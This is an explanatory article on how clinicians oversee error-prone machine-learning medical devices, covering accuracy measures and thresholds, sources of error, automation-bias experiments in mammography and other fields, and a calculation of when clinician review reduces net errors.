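# How clinicians oversee machine-learning medical devices that make errors: training, and responsibility within risk management teams

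## What errors do these devices make, and what are clinicians asked to do about them?

A machine-learning medical device is a regulated medical device, often software alone, whose output comes from a model fitted to data. Older decision-support programs apply rules that experts wrote. With machine learning, developers run an algorithm over the records or images of past patients (the training data) until the model reproduces the known answers well enough. They then measure its performance on a separate set of patients (the test data) against acceptance criteria that they should set before they begin, according to draft guidance from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025). Every such device is sometimes wrong. The manufacturer is the organisation legally responsible for designing the device and placing it on the market, and the deployer is the hospital or practice that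 puts it into use. Both commonly rely on a clinician to catch wrong outputs. Human oversight is the arrangement that lets people notice, correct, override or stop the device's output.

TriVerity, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2025, is a blood test for emergency-department patients with suspected sepsis. It measures the activity of genes involved in the body's response to infection, and a model classifies the pattern as bacterial, viral or non-infectious. That description is close to a statement of its intended use, meaning the patients, users, setting and purpose the manufacturer specifies for the device. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* gives TriVerity as an example, along with the AT-Patch, which records the heart's electrical activity over a long period. The patch's software searches the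 recording for rhythm disturbances, and a physician reviews the result. Aidoc sells software that triages scans of the blood vessels of the head, so that a radiologist can open the urgent ones first.

In September 2026 the FDA's public list held 1,614 AI-enabled devices, up from 1,451 at the previous year's count, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In December ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical equipment, also put the total at more than 1,600. The FDA compiles the list from public information and cautions that it is not exhaustive. An entry records permission to sell a device but does not show that anyone uses it. About three quarters of the entries are in radiology. Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who led the study behind GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in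 Radiology* (2026), thinks this is because radiology already had digital images, common file formats and systems for sending scans to the person who reads them.

Clinicians can usually infer less from a device's authorisation than they might expect. The great majority of AI-enabled devices reached the US market through a route called 510(k), according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). This route requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not to run a prospective trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of every device on a slightly earlier version of the list and found them for 34 of the 1,357. Only three of the 34 had trials whose main endpoint matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or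 the ability to function. For 28, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for benefit.

The true number is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, a method that would easily miss a trial begun after clearance, and they acknowledge that manufacturers may hold unpublished studies. Many of the devices do jobs, such as sharpening an image, for which nobody would expect a mortality trial. Even an undercount by a factor of ten would leave about 98% of the devices without such evidence. For most of them, a clinician can hope to know only how often the output is right.

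### Measures of accuracy and the decision threshold

Most diagnostic models produce a score for each patient, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the device flags patients who score above a threshold. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
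|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 | 2 | 285 | 665 | 96% | 70% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 43 | 7 | 95 | 855 | 86% | 90% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 33 | 17 | 19 | 931 | 66% | 98% | 63% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the device flags (at the middle threshold, 43 of 50). Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag (855 of 950). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (43 of 138), and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not (855 of 862).

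Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds five more diseased patients and adds 190 false alarms, or 38 for each extra case found. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 finds ten more and adds 76 false alarms, or about 8 for each. The best setting depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If a miss does more than 38 times as much harm, the lowest threshold does the least harm overall. If the ratio is between about 8 and 38, the middle threshold does, and below that the highest does. The ratio can't be determined from the data. It is a clinical judgement and changes with the purpose of the test. High sensitivity usually takes priority in screening, as Gitau (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, but a clinician who wants to confirm an existing suspicion may choose a different balance.

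Overall accuracy, the most familiar measure, can mislead. In the table it is highest at the threshold of 0.8, where the device is right for 964 patients in 1,000 but misses a third of those who have the disease. A program that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate. Gitau works on software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow smears, where the share of these cells helps to decide whether a patient has multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Plasma cells may be only 1 to 15% of the cells in a smear at first assessment, so a model can do badly on them and still have high overall accuracy. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) describes a model that classified skin disease better than clinicians did on artificial test cases but missed more of the malignant disease.

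Predictive value also depends on who is tested. If the middle threshold is used in a population where 1% have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the device flags 86 of the 100 people who are ill and 990 who are well among every 10,000 tested. The positive predictive value drops from 31% to 8%. Low predictive value was a concern when Apple obtained FDA authorisation for a smartwatch feature that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, because many wearers are young and at low risk. Challen reports that, in early results, follow-up recordings confirmed 34% of the alerts. The number of alerts was small, and because atrial fibrillation comes and goes, an unconfirmed alert was not necessarily false.

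Clinicians responding to an alert most want to know its positive predictive value, but manufacturers rarely publish it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found sensitivity in 24.0% of them, specificity in 22.0% and positive predictive value in 6.2%. Some of these omissions are reasonable because the list includes whole scanners, to which these measures hardly apply. A hospital can also calculate the predictive value from a device's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence of the disease among its own patients, but about three-quarters of the summaries did not report sensitivity.

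Moving a model's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a model that better distinguishes sick patients from well ones, and some widely used models do this poorly. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Abulibdeh and colleagues do not describe as an FDA-cleared device, ran in more than half of US hospitals. In the evaluation they cite, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients. Lowering its threshold would have caught more cases of sepsis but raised even more alerts.

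### Why no device is always right

Better models make fewer errors but can't eliminate them, partly because diseased and healthy patients overlap in the data. Plasma cells lie on a continuum from normal to highly abnormal, and Gitau imagines a borderline cell to which a model assigns a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor B-cell. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, calling every such cell a plasma cell will be wrong 48% of the time, and calling every one a precursor will be wrong 52% of the time. More generally, if a share *p* of the patients with a given set of measurements have the disease, any fixed answer based on those measurements alone is wrong for at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* of them. More training data improves the estimate of *p* but does not change *p* itself.

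Another measurement can change it. This is perhaps the best reason to keep a clinician in the process, since the clinician may have examined the patient, taken a history or seen last year's scan, and the model's inputs may include none of this. Challen makes a similar point about sepsis, arguing that software that monitors large volumes of data complements the clinician's skill in recognising a sick patient from the whole clinical picture.

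Developers use labels, or "known answers", both to train a model and to test it. In many fields these labels are the opinions of experts, and experts disagree. If two haematologists differ on whether a cell is a plasma cell in 10% of cases, a model's average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 95%, because it can match only one of them on each disputed cell. Developers often settle such disputes by majority vote, but Gitau objects that the resulting firm label hides the fact that the cell was borderline. With such labels, a reported accuracy of 94% means 94% agreement with a particular group of experts, whose opinions may differ somewhat from clinical reality.

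The patients a device is used on also differ from those in its training data, which specialists call distributional shift. Challen lists several sources, including different demographics, a different stage of disease, the passage of time and a different make of scanner. The published evidence often covers a limited range of patients and sites, so such differences can easily arise. Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 participants and four sites among the summaries that reported those figures. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues located, 23 took place only in the United States, and nearly all excluded children. A given device may work well elsewhere, but its accuracy there is often unknown until somebody measures it.

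### Who is in a position to see an error

For the purposes of oversight, the cause of an error matters less than whether anyone could notice it. Some errors are visible in the single case, to a clinician who looks. The image is blurred, or the patient is a child and the manufacturer validated the device on adults. The recall notices that Lin and colleagues collected include software that could flip images left to right and software that could bring up a different patient's scan for comparison. A radiologist who checks the name and the side markers has a fair chance of catching both. (Many of the recalls had nothing to do with the model, and two concerned lubricating grease, so they illustrate kinds of fault and say little about how common each one is.)

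This kind of visibility depends on what the clinician knows. Five of the twelve cardiovascular trials in the survey by Abulibdeh and colleagues excluded pregnant women, yet the same tools may well be available in an obstetric emergency. The staff will know that the patient is pregnant, but they won't know whether the device was ever tested on pregnant patients unless someone has told them.

Other errors cannot be recognized from a single output. For example, a device misses a small bleed on a good-quality scan from a patient well within its intended use, and its output looks the same as a correct "nothing found". Lin and colleagues also list recalls for such errors, including a software error that underestimated the expected radiation dose at some points in the body and a test that gave false negatives because of weak batches of reagent. To catch such an error at the time, a clinician has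 to repeat the work independently and do it better than the device did. Otherwise, clinicians discover it later, when the patient returns with more advanced disease.

Devices usually show only the more likely answer, so a clinician cannot tell a result with a 52% probability from a near certainty. Showing the probability would help if it were reliable, but Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their high-probability answers are wrong more often than the probabilities imply.

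Some faults are visible only across many cases. In the middle row of the table, the device finds 43 of 50 diseased patients. If five of those 50 have an unusual form of the disease and the device finds only two of them, its sensitivity is 40% in that subgroup but still 86% overall. A doctor who meets one such patient a year would not see enough cases to notice the pattern. Gitau gives the example of a type of plasma cell most common in high-grade myeloma, on which a model might fail while its average performance stays high. Few studies are large enough to expose a weak subgroup, and only nine of the 34 registered trials reported any subgroup analysis, most often by sex or age.

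Drift is a change in a device's performance over time because patients, equipment or practice have changed. It is equally hard to see from the bedside. If sensitivity slips from 86% to 76%, the device in the example misses five more cases per 1,000 patients. Those misses are spread over weeks and over several clinicians, each of whom may learn of one or none. A faulty update can cause the same drop overnight, and updates are routine. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 authorisations in one quarter of 2026, of which 12 came through a shortened form of 510(k) that manufacturers used largely for changes to devices already cleared. These changes included Aidoc's move of its head-scan triage towards a cloud system and a new version of Lunit's mammography software. Detecting faults of this kind requires results from many patients, so monitoring for drift falls to hospitals and manufacturers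 and cannot be left to individual clinicians.

### From error to harm

Harm means injury or damage to someone's health, so a wrong output can be harmless, as when a radiologist dismisses a false alarm in ten seconds. The FDA's adverse event database held 489 reports on the devices that Lin and colleagues studied: 458 of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. These figures offer little reassurance, because a subtle miss that nobody traces back to the software produces no report.

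In medical device regulation, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO takes this definition from ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices, and warns that the general standards on artificial intelligence define risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A hospital's data scientists and device engineers can therefore mean different things by "risk". In the medical sense, a rare error that delays stroke treatment can carry more risk than a common one that means a patient needs a second blood test.

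For a wrong output that a clinician has the chance to correct, the probability of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(output is wrong) × P(clinician does not correct it, given that it is wrong) × P(harm follows, given that nobody corrects it)

A risk control is any measure that lowers a risk, whether a safer design, a protective feature, or information and training for users. A better model lowers the first term, while the clinician's check is meant to lower the second and does not affect the others. The residual risk is what remains once all the controls are in place. It is never zero, for the reasons already given, so somebody has to decide whether the benefit justifies it.

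### Where the clinician stands

Challen observed in 2019 that people generally assume the clinician will interpret the system's recommendation and take control when the system errs. How feasible this is depends a good deal on the clinician's role in relation to the device.

A clinician may record an opinion before seeing the device's output, as when a radiologist examines a mammogram before looking at the software's marks. Because the opinion is independent, a disagreement draws attention to errors by either the clinician or the device that would otherwise stay hidden. This approach takes time, because the clinician still does all the work they would have done without the device.

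It is more convenient to read with the device's output on the screen from the start. The physician who reviews the AT-Patch's analysis is in roughly this position. A human still reads every case and can, in principle, correct both misses and false alarms. But the reader sees the device's answer before forming a view, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants.

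In a third arrangement, the clinician reviews only the patients the device flags. At the middle threshold, that means reviewing 138 patients instead of 1,000, and the clinician can rule out the 95 false alarms. But the clinician never sees the seven patients the device missed, so the whole process cannot be more sensitive than the device, however skilled or vigilant the clinician is. A doctor whose patient comes in because of a smartwatch alert is in a similar position, since wearers whose atrial fibrillation goes undetected get no alert.

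Finally, a clinician may supervise a device that acts alone, stepping in when an alarm sounds or something looks wrong. ISO's draft guidance describes devices that generate treatment options, select one and carry it out under human oversight, but with little or no direct action by the user. The clinician sees few individual cases, or sees them afterwards, and may have only minutes to intervene.

What clinicians are asked to do depends on how the deployer arranges the work around a device, not only on the type of device. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* sets out the FDA's product codes, which distinguish software for triage, notification, detection and diagnosis, but these codes describe only the software. For example, suppose triage software misses a bleed on a head scan. If radiologists still read every scan by the end of the shift, the patient waits longer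 in the queue. If a hospital under pressure gives unflagged scans only a cursory look, the same miss may mean that nobody finds the bleed, even though the software's sensitivity is the same in both hospitals.

The FDA has begun to treat a device's degree of independence as a separate dimension of risk. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither guidance nor binding. The FDA proposes to rate a function on two scales, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from purely informational output to fully autonomous action, and the other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In the examples from Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered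 Medical Devices*, a health risk score sits near the bottom of the first scale and software that prescribes medication sits at the top. The FDA would treat a function that works under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that works by itself.

Even this classification is unstable for conversational devices. The FDA is considering how a device might begin by giving a patient information and, over several turns, move into directing what the patient does. There may be no clinician present, and the discussion paper acknowledges that some users might be unable to recognise an incorrect output. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI.

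## How often do clinicians notice that the device is wrong?

The catch rate is the share of a device's wrong outputs that the clinician corrects. The higher it is, the more the clinician's check lowers risk. Hospitals seldom know their catch rate, because they would first have to find out which outputs were wrong. Researchers can measure it in experiments by giving clinicians cases with known answers, showing a wrong output with some of them, and counting how often the clinicians still decide correctly in those cases.

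### Experiments with wrong outputs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for describing breast findings, and the category helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced it, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

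According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Even the very experienced group, which had only five members, left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected.

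These percentages are catch rates. They show that many wrong suggestions got through, but not how many of the final errors those suggestions caused. The researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had not compared the results with those of radiologists working without the system. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to categorise, in which case the readers would have got a number of them wrong on their own. A reader could also reject the suggestion and then choose a different wrong category.

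*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) compared how 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with and without supposed AI support. Participants first saw 21 photographs of children's eardrums, for 30 seconds each, and classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores that one of the researchers had made up. The correct diagnosis had the highest score for 18 photographs, and a wrong diagnosis had the highest score for the other three.

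On those three photographs, accuracy fell from 41% to 25% after participants saw the wrong scores. The catch rate was therefore 25%, close to that of Dratsch's less experienced readers. But participants working alone had already misdiagnosed them 59% of the time, so the wrong scores added only 16 percentage points of error. The effect was larger among participants who had started with the right answer. They abandoned 174 of their 322 right answers (54%).

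Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, used a real model that made its own mistakes. It had performed well on the X-rays the researchers held back for testing, but it was wrong on 9 of the 21 arm and hand examinations from an Australian hospital. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three of these examinations. They first gave an opinion without the model's help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model, and later saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. This feedback improved accuracy except when the model was wrong and, among the students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality.

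There is less evidence on this question from dermatology. Hedman and colleagues mention an earlier skin cancer study in which physicians often changed their diagnosis after seeing an AI system's output, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines passages in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, and then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two with the software. When the software's suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training never made the correct diagnosis, while those who had completed their training made it 66.67% of the time. However, only about ten decisions in the experiment involved a wrong suggestion. The trained clinicians did slightly worse when the suggestion was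 correct (56.25%), probably by chance.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians, recruited through a paid online panel without credential checks. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and chose whether to accept the recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and about 84% of the correct ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. They had good reason to be more suspicious, though, because after every case they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

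Estimates vary even within mammography. In a simulation by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category, a change that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes as plausible without being obviously wrong. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the altered cases when the software gave no explanation. This is well below the failure rates in Dratsch's experiment, but Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong final category rather than automation bias.

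### Missed findings and false alarms

Clinicians make a commission error when they act on a wrong output, for example by recalling a healthy woman because software marked her mammogram. They make an omission error when they fail to act because the device gave no prompt. Most of the experiments above tested commission errors, since the device always gave an answer that the participant could accept or reject.

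Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then examined them again six weeks later with marks from Lunit's commercial software. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong, among them 14 cancers that it missed and 14 false alarms on women without cancer.

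The readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, but their specificity on the false alarms rose from 21% to 39%.

This improvement is odd if automation bias simply means doing what the machine suggests. A case that AuntMinnie describes in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may help to explain it. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious in a normal mammogram when they read it unaided, but only two did when the software displayed its marks. The software had given those marks suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. A reader may well take a low score as reassurance, even though the mark counts as a false alarm. Another possible explanation is that the readers, who all did the unaided round first, had become less ready to recall anybody by the second round. That would have lowered their sensitivity and raised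 their specificity without any bias towards the software.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), gives some support to the idea that misses are harder to catch than false alarms. In double reading, two readers examine each mammogram. Here the first was either a radiologist or commercial software, and the second was a radiologist who could see the first reader's marks. Across both kinds of first reader, the four second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

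It makes sense that clinicians would notice a device's false alarms more often than the cancers it misses, because only a false alarm directs them to a particular place to inspect.

### Clinicians who ignore correct outputs

In several experiments, clinicians had the opposite problem and relied on the device too little. This leaves their own mistakes uncorrected and raises the wrongful override rate, which is the share of the device's correct outputs that the clinician changes to a wrong decision.

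In the ear infection experiment, participants whose first diagnosis was wrong also gave a wrong final diagnosis in 746 of the 1,530 cases where the scores pointed to the right answer. Participants also abandoned 284 right answers that matched the scores. Those changes can't be attributed to the scores, so some of the switching after wrong scores was probably inconsistency too. These counts are approximate. Together they imply 78% accuracy when the scores were correct, but Hedman and colleagues report 83% elsewhere in the same paper.

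Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, found a similar reluctance among 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. The doctors checked 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and then saw the output of commercial software. The researchers used only cases that the software had got right. In 339 readings of subtle cases, the doctor at first saw no pneumothorax. After the software's alert, the doctor chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these readings but not in the other 128 (38%). Some of the 128 may not have been rejections of the alert, because a doctor who believed it might still have thought a CT scan unnecessary.

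*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently gained little from the model's better performance, but the trial did not measure why.

Clinicians may even correct software's errors more readily than a colleague's. The odds that Sossavi's second readers would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software. Telling them who the first reader was also raised the proportion of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. The effect came mainly from false alarms. In another experiment, described by Sánchez, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from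 an AI system or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to take advice when unsure. If so, replacing the software's opinion with a colleague's would not remove the problem.

### How a wrong output gets through

One proposed mechanism is that clinicians search less thoroughly once the device has searched for them. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found modest direct evidence of this. For cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) a second with the software and 0.47 without it. This decrease of about 6% seems small beside the fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. Readers may have failed to look at the cancer more often than an average over the whole image can show, or they may have looked at it and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The published figures are not detailed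 enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues also recorded eye movements. Radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas that the software flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Detection improved in that study. This shift of attention can help when the software flags the right area, but it can do harm when the cancer is elsewhere.

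A second mechanism is the difficulty of verifying an output. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the image, but a physician checking a diagnosis in a complicated case may have to redo nearly all the reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this is why devices help more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls the idea an untested hypothesis. Sossavi and colleagues report weak evidence for it. Their second readers corrected 63% of the software's false alarms on large benign calcifications, which are usually easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses. There were only 42 benign masses, and the researchers did not set out to compare how hard each kind of finding was to check.

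The third is falling vigilance when errors are rare. Human-factors researchers have long worried that people stop watching a reliable automatic system closely, and Sánchez traces the concept of automation bias to research in aviation. Clinicians plausibly do the same, but this is an inference from aviation and process control. A direct test would give comparable groups of clinicians the same task with different device error rates, and none of the experiments described here did that.

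Software misses cancers far less often in screening practice than in the experiments. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to mammography screening with AI support or to standard double reading. With AI support, screening found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next round. Even software that missed every one of those cancers would miss fewer than one per 100 women screened, whereas the software in Taib's test set missed 14 in 60. A reader in a screening programme might go days or weeks without seeing a cancer that the software had missed.

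An RSNA chart shows that both inexperienced and experienced readers in Dratsch's study spent less time per mammogram, on average, as the experiment went on. They may have begun to check less carefully, or they may just have got used to the program.

Clinicians perhaps mention time pressure most readily as a reason for missing device errors, but the evidence for it here is the weakest. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the groups also read different cases, so any difference could have come from the time limit or the cases. Hedman's participants had 30 seconds per photograph both with and without the scores, so that study did not compare time limits. It is reasonable to expect hurried clinicians to check less, particularly when checking takes effort. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms with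 no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more, so extra marks seem to slow reading. But this does not establish how many more errors clinicians miss when time is short.

### Stated trust and actual acceptance

Asking staff how far they trust a device may be a poor way for a hospital to find out whether they rely on it too much. Choudhury's participants rated each recommendation on a seven-point scale for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, they rated the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on average than the correct ones. They sensed that something was wrong, but still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

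Some of this gap arises because participants could only accept or reject each recommendation. Someone who trusts one recommendation at 5 and another at 4 may accept both, because the added doubt is too weak to change the decision. Participants also could not ask for another test or call a colleague, whereas in a hospital a mild doubt might at least lead a clinician to check again.

Rainey's radiographers reported less trust in the model at the end of the experiment than at the beginning, but its feedback did not help them when it was wrong. Trusting a model less is sensible when it is wrong on 9 of 21 examinations, but that does not help a radiographer identify which 9 are wrong.

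Clinicians' confidence in their own decisions is no better as a warning that the device is wrong. In the autism experiment, their confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong. In the ear infection experiment, accuracy on the three misleading photographs fell by 16 points after the wrong scores appeared, but average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6. Confidence on these photographs was lower than on the others even before the scores appeared, which suggests that participants recognised them as difficult.

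### Does experience protect?

Makers and hospitals could take some comfort if experience reliably protected clinicians against wrong outputs. In Dratsch's results, the very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong outputs as the inexperienced ones. Experienced clinicians may be more willing to reject a wrong output, or they may simply be better at the task. In the experiment by Hedman and colleagues, participants diagnosed the same three photographs with and without the wrong scores, so the effect of the scores can be separated from the participants' skill at the task.

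| Clinical experience | Participants | Right without the scores | Right with the wrong scores | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors caught the wrong scores twice as often as the students, but the wrong scores lowered their accuracy by at least as many percentage points. Proportionally, they did somewhat better, losing about a third of their correct answers while the students lost about half. Most of their advantage came from already being better at diagnosing eardrums. Three misleading photographs are too few to support a closer comparison.

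Experience seems to help most against false alarms. When Dratsch's system suggested too high a category, inexperienced readers were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the software, but only 7 of 30 when they saw its marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

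There is much less reason to think that experience protects clinicians from overlooking findings that the software misses. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years of experience, and their sensitivity still fell by 32 points on the cancers that the software missed. A specialist who recognises a harmless variant of an artery can confidently reject a mark on it, but that knowledge helps less when there is no mark and the specialist has not looked closely at the right place. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a few small experiments, and a larger one that tested both kinds of error at each level of experience could overturn it.

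The wider literature is mixed on whether expertise helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Two reported that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. Of ten studies that looked at how expertise affected clinicians' actions, five found that experts agreed with the system less often and five found no clear relationship. Agreeing less often does not necessarily mean catching more errors, since an expert who rejected all advice would also agree less often. Sánchez notes that familiarity with AI does not guarantee protection either, citing a trial in which incorrect advice misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course.

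### From the experiment to the hospital

Most of these experiments differ from practice in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. Some, including Dratsch's and Hedman's, used simulated devices, so the researchers could make the wrong outputs more or less believable than real ones. Real errors also tend to fall on hard cases, where the clinician is more likely to be wrong too. Experiments with a real model, such as Taib's and Rainey's, preserve this link, but a researcher who chooses the errors can break it.

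The rate of wrong outputs was also far higher than anyone would accept in a device on the market. It was 14% in the ear infection experiment, 30% in the main part of Dratsch's, 47% in Taib's and 52% in Choudhury's. Participants who see an error every few cases have more reason to stay alert than clinicians who see one a month, so the experiments may overstate how often clinicians catch errors. But they may also understate it, because no patient was at stake. A radiologist who knows that a mistake could harm somebody may take more care, and may be able to look at last year's images or ask a colleague. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger, so it would be a mistake to treat 20% or 50% as the rate at which clinicians catch errors in a working hospital.

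Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson's review took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. However, low reliance also occurs outside the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change.

The randomised trials that Sánchez reviews measure the combined performance of clinician and device, not how often clinicians notice the device's errors. In MASAI, cancer came to light between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard-reading group. The AI group's rate should have been the higher one if readers had depended on the software so heavily that its misses outweighed its help. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, software that highlights suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found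 at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Readers may still have missed some cancers because the software gave no prompt, while finding a larger number because it did, and the totals can't distinguish this from readers catching every error.

Such results are also specific to the devices and settings studied. The Epic Sepsis Model missed most cases of sepsis, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had presumably dismissed many of those alerts one at a time, but according to Sánchez, the model had been in routine use without anyone recognising how poorly it performed.

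## How much safety does a clinician's check add?

A clinician who checks a device's output can correct its mistakes, but can also change a right answer to a wrong one. The probability of harm calculated earlier covers only cases where the device is wrong, so it leaves out the errors clinicians introduce. A hospital has to count both the corrections and the new errors to judge whether the check makes patients safer overall.

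### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose a device gives a yes-or-no answer, such as disease or no disease, and the clinician makes the final decision. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. The clinician leaves a share 1 − *c* of the wrong outputs uncorrected and turns a share *w* of the correct ones into errors. The share of cases that end in a wrong decision is therefore

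*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Without the check it would be *e*. The check reduces the number of errors only if the clinician corrects more than they introduce:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

How much safety a clinician's check adds depends on how often the device is wrong. Suppose a clinician reviews 10,000 cases, correcting 50% of the device's errors and wrongly overriding 2% of its correct outputs. If the device is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 500 errors. The clinician corrects 250 of them but introduces 190 new ones, leaving 440. If the device is wrong 1% of the time, it makes 100 errors. The clinician corrects 50 but introduces 198, leaving 248, more than twice as many as the device made alone.

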